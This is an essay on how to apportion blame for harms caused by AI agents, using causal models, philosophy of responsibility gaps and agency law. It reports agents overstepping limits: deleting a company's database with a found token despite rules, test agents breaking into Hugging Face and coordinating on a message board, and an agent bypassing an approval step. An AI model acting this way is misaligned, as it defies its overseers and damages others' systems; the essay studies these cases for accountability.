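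The company's degree of blame is now 0, though the same beliefs gave it 0.1 before. It thought its credential mattered in only one situation, and there the contractor's credential would have allowed the deletion anyway, so withholding its own would not have made the harm any less likely.

Suppose instead that the company believed its credential was the only one and that an agent had a 0.2 chance of misusing it. Withholding the credential would then have lowered the probability of a deletion by 0.2. If a safer credential would have cost 2 more on a scale where N is 10, the company's blameworthiness is 0.2 × 8/10, or 0.16. If it would have cost 8 more, the company's blameworthiness is 0.04.

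The dispute between Crane and Abdelwahab over whether customers could limit a token is partly about how easily PocketOS could have prevented the harm. If Crane is right, PocketOS could not have protected itself with a narrower token, though it could still have easily kept the token away from the agent. Railway's alternative would probably have been easy to implement too, since its dashboard already delayed deletions.

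The company and the contractor can both score 0 even though together they made the deletion possible, which is hard to accept. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognised this problem in an example where fishermen empty a shared fishery. Each fisherman correctly expects the others to overfish, so no single fisherman's restraint would have helped. Each therefore scores close to zero, although together they plainly caused the collapse.

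### Shapley shares

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, deal with this by assigning blame to the group first. A group's blameworthiness depends on how much it could have reduced the chance of harm by coordinating, discounted by how burdensome coordinating would have been. Two parties who had never heard of each other would deserve little blame as a group for failing to compare lists of credentials, but two departments of one firm would deserve more because they could easily have done so.

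They then divide the group's total using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain or cost. If the parties correct their conduct one after another, a party's share is the difference its correction makes when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order. Suppose, for simplicity, that coordination would have been free and that the deletion was otherwise certain. The agent can hold back its command, and the company and the contractor can each withdraw a credential. These three corrections can come in six orders. In four of them, the database becomes safe when the agent holds back its command. In the other two, both credentials are withdrawn first, and the database becomes safe with the second withdrawal, which is the company's in one order and the contractor's in the other. The command therefore gets 2/3 and each credential 1/6.

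These shares sum to 1, which makes them more appealing than degrees of responsibility for dividing costs, although courts have their own ways of setting percentages of fault. The shares also have a mathematical justification. Friedenberg and Halpern set three conditions: the shares must add up to the group's blame, renaming the parties must make no difference, and a party that contributes at least as much to every possible group in one scenario as in another must get at least as large a share. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value meets conditions of this kind, so anyone who rejects the resulting shares must also reject at least one of the conditions.

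In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so it makes no sense to ask how much of it is due to the carrots. This seems right about some failures. A broad credential does no harm unless something misuses it, and an agent with no credentials can delete very little. Saying that the command's causal share was two thirds describes the averaging procedure better than it describes the event.

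Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found another defect in Shapley division. An agent's share of the blame can rise when it performs better and the other agents behave as before. This can happen if the agent adapts so closely to the others' mistakes that it would hold them back if they performed at their best. The defect could matter if developers built agents to avoid blame. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they might incur. Under Shapley division, such an agent might do its job worse to reduce its share of the blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method without this defect, but it leaves part of the blame unassigned.

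### Choosing what goes into the model

All these numbers depend on which factors the analyst includes. Suppose the cloud provider in the two-credential case required no confirmation, and a confirmation step would have stopped the deletion. Counting the lack of confirmation as a factor lowers the command's Shapley share from 2/3 to 5/12, although the event itself is unchanged.

| Factor | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Shapley share with the missing step included |
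|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's command | Yes | 1 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| Company's credential | No | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Contractor's credential | No | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Missing confirmation step | Yes, if included | 1, if included | Not in the model | 5/12 |

Degree of responsibility is more stable here, since the scores for the command and the credentials stay the same. However, it is just as sensitive to how the analyst groups factors. If one company issued both credentials and the analyst treats them as a single factor, that factor has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2 in the model without the missing step. Counted separately, the two credentials have a combined Shapley share of 1/3. A firm could therefore benefit from arguing that its departments were separate parties.

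*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measured how omitting a whole class of factors affects the attribution of blame. The study planted known causes of loss in 545 episodes in which simulated agents handled payment problems, such as an order whose settlement message never arrives. One attribution method considered only what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It attributed the loss to the agent in every episode where the infrastructure was at fault, wrongly assigning agents $114,383.40 in losses. Sharma acknowledges that this result was inevitable because the model could not represent a lost message.

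Repairing one message at a time identified most of the causes but none in the 70 episodes where either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, as with the two credentials. Shapley division got every episode right, and so did searching for the smallest set of repairs that would remove the loss, with much less computation. The agents were fixed scripts, so replaying an episode always gave the same result, but language models are less predictable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles this by rerunning an agent from a chosen step and comparing the spread of outcomes, but according to Sharma, it too varies only the agent's steps. An incident review that lists only the agent's actions has the same bias.

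Results also depend on how detailed the model is and which hypothetical situations the analyst allows. Suppose the logs show that the agent used the company's credential and never touched the contractor's. In a model that distinguishes having a credential from using it, the company's credential scores 1 and the contractor's scores 0. The score of 1 requires the analyst to imagine an agent that lacks the company's credential and still tries to delete the database, but ignores the contractor's credential even though it is available. If the analyst rules that situation out as too odd, the company's score returns to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern reach the same scores in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) decides which situations to allow using a ranking of what is normal, which the analyst must supply.

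Foresight is the hardest input to settle. Both degree of blame and blameworthiness can be calculated from any set of probabilities, and the choice of set can decide the case. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's known side effect. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor believed, but high based on what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. If the company that issued the credential should have put the chance of the deletion at 0.8 instead of 0.2, its degree of blame rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

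The formulas can show how much PocketOS's blame would rise if it ought to have known of Anthropic's published warning about Opus 4.6 and misplaced tokens, but not whether a small company ought to read the system card of a model it uses through somebody else's product.

### Teams of people and AI systems

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, applied these ideas to diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. An AI model decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a stronger model standing in for a doctor. The pair made 158 errors. In 73 of them, the first model should have passed the case on, because the stand-in would have been right. The blame for those errors falls on the first model and on whoever designed its rule for asking for help. In two, the first model did pass the case on and the stand-in got it wrong, so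 the blame falls on the doctor it represents.

In the remaining 83 errors, the AI did not ask for help and the stand-in would have been wrong too, so asking would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues still blame the AI and the designer for these errors, because they hold that a responsible system should always consider whether a human might do better. This rule is reasonable for encouraging good design, but it does not measure what caused the errors. It also leaves the human responsible for only two of the 158 errors, and a real doctor who had agreed to let an overconfident system work alone might deserve more of the blame.

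The X-ray system makes one decision per patient, whereas a coding agent takes many steps, each of which affects what people and other software do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) works through a sepsis case in which an AI and a clinician both influence a patient's treatment. To judge one treatment choice, it considers what each of them would have done next if that choice had been different. Software agents need the same kind of analysis, because the PocketOS agent might have stopped or looked for another token if a command had been refused.

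In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to cover everyone from the model's developer to the deployer. They define a party's causal contribution as how much the probability of harm would fall if that party's decisions were absent and everything else stayed the same. The contribution counts only if a reasonably informed actor in that role would have foreseen the harm. The shares must sum to 1, and any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or certification, but failed to.

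Hu and colleagues want to prevent parties from using a system's complexity to avoid responsibility, so their definition assigns some responsibility to anyone who made a real and foreseeable contribution. But like the but-for test, it measures contribution by removing one party at a time. In the two-credential case, the company and the contractor each have a contribution of zero because of the other, so both escape responsibility however foreseeable the deletion was. To hold them responsible, the definition would also have to measure the effect of removing parties in groups.

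## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what nobody intended

Nobody at PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic wanted the database deleted, and OpenAI did not want its agents inside Hugging Face. A causal model can estimate how much each party's decisions contributed to such an outcome, but a party deserves blame for its contribution only if it did something wrong. Some philosophers think that when sufficiently independent software causes harm, there may be no one to blame, even if the record of who did what is complete.

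### The responsibility gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) describes two conditions for blame, besides having caused the harm, that moral philosophers widely accept. The person must have had some control over whether the harm happened, and must have known that it could happen or been at fault for not knowing.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines, there can be nobody who meets these conditions. He starts with ordinary machines, whose makers pass control to users through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. For everyday objects, common knowledge takes the place of the manual. Someone who burns down their own house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

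Matthias then describes how makers lose control as programming methods change. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct any mistake. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models, stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers find out what it will do only by testing it. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour changes after the tests, and mistakes are part of how it learns. A software agent also acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault too late to step in. The user has no more control than the maker, because nobody can write a manual that predicts what such a machine will do.

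One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted that particular wait. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

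In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whether the machine itself could be responsible. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers are to blame if they were negligent. Otherwise, he argues, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, since an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander who sent the aircraft is a better candidate. Officers who fire long-range artillery accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and they are held responsible if one does. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the aircraft really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Sparrow thinks that blaming the aircraft would make sense only if it could be punished, and that only something that can suffer can be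 punished. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame. He expects sophisticated machines to stay in this position for the foreseeable future.

These arguments fit current software agents only partly. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so its developer can test the same model that customers will use. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, for example, revealed its habit of using misplaced tokens. But the developer can't test the model on every file, credential and error message it will come across as an agent. So the claims about unreadable weights and distant makers apply better to current agents than the claim about machines that keep learning in use.

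### Other gaps

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, observes that victims of harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that many philosophers think they are right to. As robots take on more work, they will cause more harm but are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving punishment, so the desire for retribution will have no proper target. Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than a gap in legal liability. One plausible reason is that a person can pay compensation, but cannot deserve punishment, on another's behalf.

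Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility" covers several things, and that one can be absent while others are present. This table applies their distinctions to the incidents of 2026.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The PocketOS deletion, if every party has a good excuse |
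| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own conduct to one another | PocketOS could tell the rental firms what its agent did, but could not be sure why |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | AISI had to answer for tests of models that private companies had built |
| Active responsibility | People who know about their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | OpenAI's incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board |

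AISI published an explanation, so its case shows only where a gap might open. OpenAI's case is the most worrying of the four because the people whose job was to respond did not understand what they needed to respond to. That was a fault in the organisation, whatever one concludes about the philosophy of machine autonomy.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced the culpability gap long before learning machines did, by dividing work among so many people that each had a legitimate excuse.

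### Many hands and three other barriers

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, as one of four barriers to accountability. She and her colleagues revisited the barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). In her account, accountable people step forward to answer for harms they are to blame for, and they are to blame if they caused the harm through some fault of their own. Each barrier disrupts a different part of this.

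*Many hands* make it hard to see who caused the harm. The problem arises at four levels: companies in which no one person makes every decision, teams that write separate parts of a program, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may itself be faulty. The PocketOS deletion involved at least the first three. Cooper and colleagues add that with machine learning the problem recurs inside each component, because developers build products on models that other groups assembled from other people's work. They consider tracing the harm through these layers technically difficult but possible. If they are right, someone is usually responsible even when many hands make that person hard to identify.

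Bugs make it hard to see whether anyone was at fault. Software firms have long described errors as natural hazards, in Nissenbaum's words the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". As tools improve, an error that was once unavoidable can become careless. A language model's tendency to break some of its instructions may be unavoidable for now, but a cloud service can be built to ask for confirmation before it deletes a database.

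Treating *the computer as a scapegoat* hides the people who could answer for the harm. Computers now do jobs that people used to be responsible for, so blaming the computer seems natural when a job goes wrong. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death, but it intended nothing. Jake Cooper's remark that a "rogue customer AI" had deleted the PocketOS data comes close to this scapegoating, although the word "customer" also shifted some of the blame to PocketOS.

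*Ownership without liability* separates accountability from blame. Software firms own and profit from their products but use licence terms to refuse responsibility for what goes wrong. They may do this even when it is clear who was at fault.

### What a broken limit adds

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly worried about machines that do something nobody predicted. But when an agent breaks a rule, somebody had usually foreseen the danger and written the rule to prevent it. OpenAI told its agents to use only the specified weakness. The PocketOS agent had standing instructions not to run destructive git commands or guess. A company that has written such a rule can't easily claim that the danger was a complete surprise.

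The rule also counts in the company's favour, because it was an attempt to prevent the harm. How much it counts depends on how well the company could expect it to work. A written instruction restrains an agent only if the agent follows it, whereas a narrow token restrains even an agent that ignores its instructions, at least until it finds another token. A rule is also a weaker excuse once agents have started breaking it. OpenAI's agents had already gone beyond their instructions when the company restarted its tests on 7 July. The company had made repairs, so it was not relying on the instruction alone, but it could no longer reasonably expect the agents to follow it.

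Much depends on how precisely someone must be able to foresee the harm. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would find Hugging Face tokens online and use them on 11 July. Matthias seems to require foresight almost that precise. He writes in a note that a statistical fact, such as that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, guarantees nothing about a given lift and so does not settle who is responsible. But people rarely require that much foresight. Most people would blame a driver who sets off exhausted and crashes, even though the driver could not have predicted where the crash would happen. Goetze's condition requires only that the person knew, or should have known, that the harm could result.

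People who foresaw the *kind* of harm therefore can't plead surprise, but they aren't necessarily to blame. Every surgeon knows that some patients will die, and we don't blame a surgeon for a death that came despite proper care. Blame also depends on whether the risk was worth taking and whether the precautions were adequate. In OpenAI's case, the restart and the absence of reasoning monitors from the tests therefore matter more than anyone's failure to predict a raid on Hugging Face.

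People can still disagree about how broadly to describe the kind of danger that was foreseen. Almost everyone knows that AI agents sometimes do harm, and if that were enough, every user would have foreseen every harm. The risk that a model may use a credential it finds is specific enough to act on, and Anthropic knew about it. The PocketOS case is harder to classify because its agent's rule mentioned git commands but not cloud volumes. Whoever wrote the rule foresaw the danger if the relevant kind is "irreversible commands", but not if it is "deletion through Railway".

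PocketOS also did not know what its token could do, and philosophers disagree about when such ignorance is blameworthy. As Goetze reports, Michael Zimmerman thinks blame for an ignorant act must trace back to an earlier act the person knew was wrong. On that view, PocketOS escapes blame for its ignorance unless somebody there knowingly skipped a check they should have made. George Sher thinks people can be to blame without realising they were doing wrong, if the ignorance comes from their own attitudes and habits. Sher's view is much harsher on a busy engineer who never thought to ask, and it seems closer to how people ordinarily judge carelessness.

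Sparrow says that if a manufacturer has made a weapon's limitations clear, those who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. By that reasoning, Anthropic's system card moved some of the responsibility for token misuse from Anthropic to its customers. This applies only to customers who could be expected to read the warning and act on it, a description that fits Cursor much better than PocketOS. A warning also doesn't excuse a maker from fixing what it could have fixed.

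People can be responsible for what they should have foreseen as well as what they did foresee, so a firm may not avoid responsibility by writing no rules, even if a written rule is evidence of foresight. AISI gave its agents no instruction against approaching real people, and so left no record of having expected it. But a tester that puts hacking agents on the open internet ought to consider whom they might contact.

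### Replies that keep people to blame

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think they matter. An agent that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means is a hard case for all three groups, because the person who set the goal wanted the result but had ruled out the method.

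Among the doubters, Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Peter Königs has asked those who believe in a responsibility gap to say more precisely when it arises and why it would be so bad. Alex Leveringhaus holds that users are responsible for what an AI causes if they knowingly ran the risk, according to a summary in Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021).

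This answer works well when software uses means that its operator had forbidden. OpenAI had forbidden its agents to go beyond the specified weakness, but it ran the tests knowing that they might do so anyway, and it is to blame for running that risk. It is not to blame in the way that a person who had decided to break into Hugging Face would be. Similarly, in Sparrow's example, an officer who carelessly launches the aircraft has done wrong but has not chosen to kill prisoners. The victims' anger is proportionate to the killing, but the officer can be blamed only for carelessness. Because of that mismatch, Danaher's retribution gap remains even when people are substantially at fault.

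Other philosophers argue that people act through the machine. Sven Nyholm treats robots such as self-driving cars as collaborating with humans under human supervision, and concludes that responsibility belongs mainly to the humans. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and can be responsible because they are in command.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, applies a similar idea to language models, borrowing from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A speed bump keeps slowing drivers down, as its engineer intended, long after the engineer has left. A model's behaviour likewise reflects the judgement of the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted its guiding principles. Singhal argues that when a model "goes rogue", it crosses a line that people drew without anticipating the circumstances.

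These views are somewhat harder to defend when the act was prohibited. If a manager sends an assistant to get a document and forbids theft, and the assistant steals it, it would be odd to say that the manager stole, even though the errand was the manager's. The manager's responsibility then depends on whether the manager made theft likely, for example by setting an impossible deadline. OpenAI did something quite similar when it gave unsolved tasks to a model trained to persist. Singhal is right that people set the limits, but wrong to assume that a breach always reveals a situation they had not foreseen, since by July OpenAI had already seen its agents breach them.

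The idea that people act through their software is least convincing for the agent that attacked after another agent posted "GO". No person gave that order or knew about it, so it is a stretch to say that a person acted through it. OpenAI's supervision failed, and that failure is a better basis for blame than the claim that the attack was OpenAI's own act.

### Taking responsibility

A third group accepts that nobody may deserve blame and asks whether someone can take responsibility anyway. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This addresses Sparrow's worry about fairness, since an officer who has agreed to bear the blame has little reason to object to being singled out. Maximilian Kiener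 denies that people can make themselves liable to blame and punishment in this way. He thinks they can take on the lighter burden of being answerable, even after the harm has occurred.

Anthropic did something similar in July when it treated the repairs after its own incidents as its responsibility alone. A person can take responsibility even when an agent has broken its instructions, because they aren't claiming to have wanted or allowed the act. But somebody has to volunteer. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and Railway's chief executive blamed a rogue AI. Volunteering can also hide other people's faults, since nobody needs to ask what Irregular should have done differently if Anthropic takes all the responsibility.

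Goetze thinks that some people have a duty to take responsibility whether or not they feel like it. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. The parents did nothing wrong, but they ought to apologise and help clean up, and we would think badly of them if they only scolded the child, as a stranger might. Goetze explains this duty by "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins. Developers choose a system's training data and goals and decide when it is ready, so their agency is entangled with what the system does. They may not be to blame for the harm, but they should apologise, explain, make amends and correct the system.

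Goetze's account deals better than the other replies with cases where an agent pursues its goal by forbidden means. In such cases, the developer may have tried to prevent exactly what happened, and may be as horrified by it as anybody. Goetze concludes that it would be unfair to treat the act as an expression of the developer's values, but that the developer still owes something. This remains true when the agent ignored an instruction, just as parents still owe an apology for a child's misbehaviour when they had told the child to behave.

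The theory is weaker on how much each party owes. Goetze makes the duty stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. That makes sense for parents, but it also implies that an engineer who cares little about the job owes less than a devoted one. The theory also gives little guidance for dividing duties between Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS. Companies may find it attractive even when someone is to blame, because it describes what people owe when no one is. An apology and a better safeguard would be the right response to an unforeseeable accident, but not a full answer to a decision to restart a test that had already gone wrong.

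More recently, John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic whichever way they go, and handing them to a machine could spare people a heavy burden. The argument may have merit for decisions such as medical rationing, but it is little help here, because Crane had never handed anyone a choice about his database.

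### Blaming the agent itself

Most philosophers consider it a mistake to blame software, although experiments suggest that ordinary people are more willing to do it. Stuart and Kneer describe three theories of blame. In the first, blame is a judgement, possibly an unemotional one, that somebody deserves a poor moral grade or has shown ill will. In the second, it is an emotion such as resentment. In the third, its purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. To many philosophers, software seems an unsuitable target for blame under any of these theories.

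The first theory is the most promising for anyone who disagrees. It seems natural to grade the OpenAI agents that refused to attack Hugging Face more highly than those that joined in, but we can grade a chess program's moves too. A poor grade for conduct becomes blame only if something like ill will or disregard lies behind the conduct, and the agents' recorded reasoning is uncertain evidence of that.

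Philosophers who accept that a machine could be blamed set conditions for it. Sparrow requires that the machine's suffering could move us to sympathy, and that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we punished it for something it had not done. He doubts that any machine will ever qualify. Goetze requires the capacity for moral reflection that most people have, not just the ability to follow programmed moral rules, but he does not require the agent to be human or even alive.

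Thomas Hellström sets a lower standard for moral responsibility. In Goetze's summary, he suggests that a system trained by reinforcement, in which rewards and penalties shape its behaviour, might respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that this is closer to retraining a dangerous dog, because it only manages the system. Blaming people involves treating them as members of a moral community who can answer us.

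The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues, against Sparrow, that there could be reasons to punish a machine. Sparrow himself admits in a note that punishment meant to educate or rehabilitate may not require suffering. If correction is the only aim, retraining could perhaps count as punishment. But retraining would do little for victims who want somebody to get what they deserve, so the retribution gap would remain.

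Punishment also needs a target, and it is hard to find a suitable one among software agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and those that refused were mostly separate runs of the same few models, so retraining a model would change the successors of both. Punishing a single run makes even less sense, because the run ends before anyone has read its log.

Some critics object to blaming machines mainly because it shields people from responsibility. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that the more we humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can avoid responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Singhal reverses the idea, arguing that with a "rogue" model, the machine takes the blame and protects the people behind it. California no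 longer lets defendants escape liability by pleading that an AI acted autonomously, which suggests that its legislators shared this concern.

Blaming the machine need not excuse the people involved. When two people commit a wrong together, one's guilt does not reduce the other's. Sparrow assumes in his main argument that if a machine acts on its own, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. He calls this an oversimplification in a note, since others may be responsible for the circumstances in which it acted or for helping it. Even if a future agent did deserve blame for breaking into someone's systems, people would still be responsible for giving it the task and leaving it unwatched.

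## When the law treats the software's act as its principal's act

The law often holds one person liable for what another did, even if the first did nothing wrong. An employer pays when its delivery driver runs someone over, and a company must honour a contract that its sales manager signed. In English-speaking countries, many of these rules come from the law of agency, which defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Much of agency law concerns agents who did what they had been told not to do, so it is an obvious place to look for rules about software that acts on somebody's behalf.

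American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of agency law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Judges give the Restatement a lot of weight, although it isn't a statute.

### Authority and ratification

A human agent has *actual authority* to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who at 3 p.m. tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably has authority to do this, because the employer stressed the urgency and didn't mention the cost.

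The same test counts against an agent who follows an instruction too literally. PocketOS's agent had a rule against destructive git commands, which didn't literally cover deleting the company's database. But a human engineer who had read that rule could hardly have believed that the company would welcome the deletion by another route. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement requires an agent to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". The gap in the rule's wording would therefore not have helped the engineer much.

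The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's commands and permission settings could be evidence of what an AI agent was expressly allowed to do. Repeatedly letting it perform a kind of task without stepping in could be evidence of implied permission. By that reasoning, users who approve every request without reading it may be widening the agent's authority.

*Apparent authority* protects outsiders. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that an agent has authority and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances aren't enough. A shop that puts someone behind the till gives customers reason to believe that this person can sell its goods, even if it has privately told the person not to sell the most expensive ones.

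Railway defended the PocketOS deletion by saying that the request came with a valid token, which resembles an argument from apparent authority. But the appearance of authority has to come from the principal, and Railway created part of the appearance it relied on when it decided what a token made for web domains could do.

*Ratification* occurs when a principal learns of an unauthorised act and accepts it, for instance by knowingly keeping the benefits. The principal is then treated as if they had authorised the act from the start. If the assistant that booked gym classes too far ahead had been a person, and the user found out but went to the classes anyway, the user would probably have ratified the bookings. Under the Restatement, a principal can't ratify only the convenient part of a single transaction, so if the assistant had removed another customer from the waiting list as part of making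 a booking, the user might have to answer for the removal too.

### Forbidden methods and the scope of employment

Authority mostly matters in deciding who is bound by a contract. When an employee injures someone or damages something, courts usually ask instead whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment. If so, the employer is vicariously liable, meaning it pays for the employee's wrong even if it was careful itself.

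The classic English case on disobedient employees is Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862). A driver pulled his horse-drawn omnibus across the road to stop a rival from passing, and damaged the rival's omnibus. The company had given its drivers a card telling them not to race with or obstruct other omnibuses. The company was still liable, because the driver had been doing his job, though in a forbidden way, for what he took to be the company's benefit. If he had blocked the road for some purpose of his own, the company would not have been liable. Willes, one of the judges, said that a master couldn't escape liability by giving his servant secret instructions.

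The same company won a later case, Beard v London General Omnibus Company (1900), in which a conductor had turned an omnibus round at the end of its route and injured someone. The company won because driving wasn't part of a conductor's job and nobody had shown that it had authorised him to drive. An employer can therefore limit its liability by limiting what the job is, but not by forbidding bad ways of doing it, though the two can be hard to distinguish in practice.

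Section 7.07 of the Restatement contains the modern American test for scope of employment. Employees act within that scope when they perform work the employer has assigned or engage in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. An act is outside it when it occurs within an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

If a human engineer had deleted PocketOS's database, the deletion would almost certainly have been within the scope of employment, because the engineer would have been doing assigned work in staging and trying to fix a problem blocking it. The same goes for an incident in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from IMDA, the Singapore government agency that oversees the digital economy. An AI agent had fixed a bug, but the head of engineering, who had to approve the change, was off work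 in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. An employee who did that would have been doing the company's work, though in breach of a rule about *how* to release code.

OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. Their conduct resembles that of a person who is hired to take a hacking test, told to use only one specified weakness, and breaks into another company to steal the answers. Cheating defeats the purpose of a test, which suggests that the break-in served only the cheat. But OpenAI had assigned the task of finding the hidden strings, and an employee who cheats to produce the result the boss asked for may still intend to serve the boss. The Restatement's phrase "any purpose" favours liability when motives are mixed. OpenAI and METR stressed different motives for the agents' conduct, and that difference would matter legally under this test.

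Section 7.07 applies only to employees, defined as agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of their work. Independent contractors usually fall outside it. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's worry that applying such rules to software would reward neglect, because operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The worry is fair, but the Restatement's definition partly addresses it, because a deployer that could have restricted or halted its agent had the right to control it, even if no one was monitoring it.

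### Why a program is not an agent in law

All these comparisons imagine a person in the software's place. A comment in the Restatement rejects treating the software itself as an agent, stating that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". It classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kolt points out that the words "at present" qualify the comment, and that it cites only one article in support, although other scholars had already argued the opposite. Matthew Scherer later challenged the Restatement's position, observing in 2018 that agency law fully allows for intelligent agents who use their discretion and sometimes defy their instructions. That describes current software agents well, but the doctrine also depends on things that software doesn't have.

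The first problem with treating software as a legal agent is consent. An agency relationship begins when the principal asks someone to act and that person agrees. Desai and Riedl argue that software can't agree to anything, since people build it and switch it on. Agency law also relies on the fear of penalties to deter agents from overstepping. A human agent who oversteps may lose commission, owe damages or go to prison, but a program has no money to pay damages and can't fear having to pay them. Finally, a human agent owes the principal duties of loyalty, care and honesty. Developers can train a program to behave loyally, but nobody can sue it if it doesn't.

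It is also unclear who the principal would be. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes how the company that trained a model, the one that hosts it, the one that built a product around it and the user all shape what it does. If an airline's AI agent books a flight for a passenger, for example, the passenger is at best a third party to the airline's dealings. Desai and Riedl find the same ambiguity in OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models, under which a shop's AI assistant is right to decline to sell a customer a competitor's product. They conclude that such an assistant would be the shop's legal agent, if it counted as anyone's.

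*Agents Aren't Agents* also rejects the idea that the provider is the user's agent and the software is the provider's subagent, like a junior colleague whom an estate agent sends to show a house. The paper argues that a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests before those of the agent who appointed it. Software can't be personally liable, and developers' instructions usually override users' when the two conflict. The paper prefers to treat the provider as the agent and make it wholly responsible for what the software does. This works well for a service that promises to represent somebody, but is less convincing for a coding tool that a company runs on its own machines with its own credentials.

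### Two consequences of calling the software a tool

A principal can often refuse to honour a contract that a human agent had no actual or apparent authority to make. If a program is only an instrument, its deployer loses this defence, because a tool has no authority to exceed. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks this is a reason not to apply agency law to AI. In the hardest cases, a system acts beyond its user's direction, and agency law would let the user avoid responsibility.

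The outsider may also lose protection, because software is not strictly an agent and so there is no apparent authority to rely on. An outsider can normally sue a human agent who falsely claims to have authority, and an agent who conceals the existence of a principal is personally bound by the contract, but neither remedy is of any use against a program.

| Situation | Human agent | Program treated as a tool |
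|---|---|---|
| It makes a contract it was told not to make | The principal may escape unless there was apparent authority | The deployer can't plead lack of authority |
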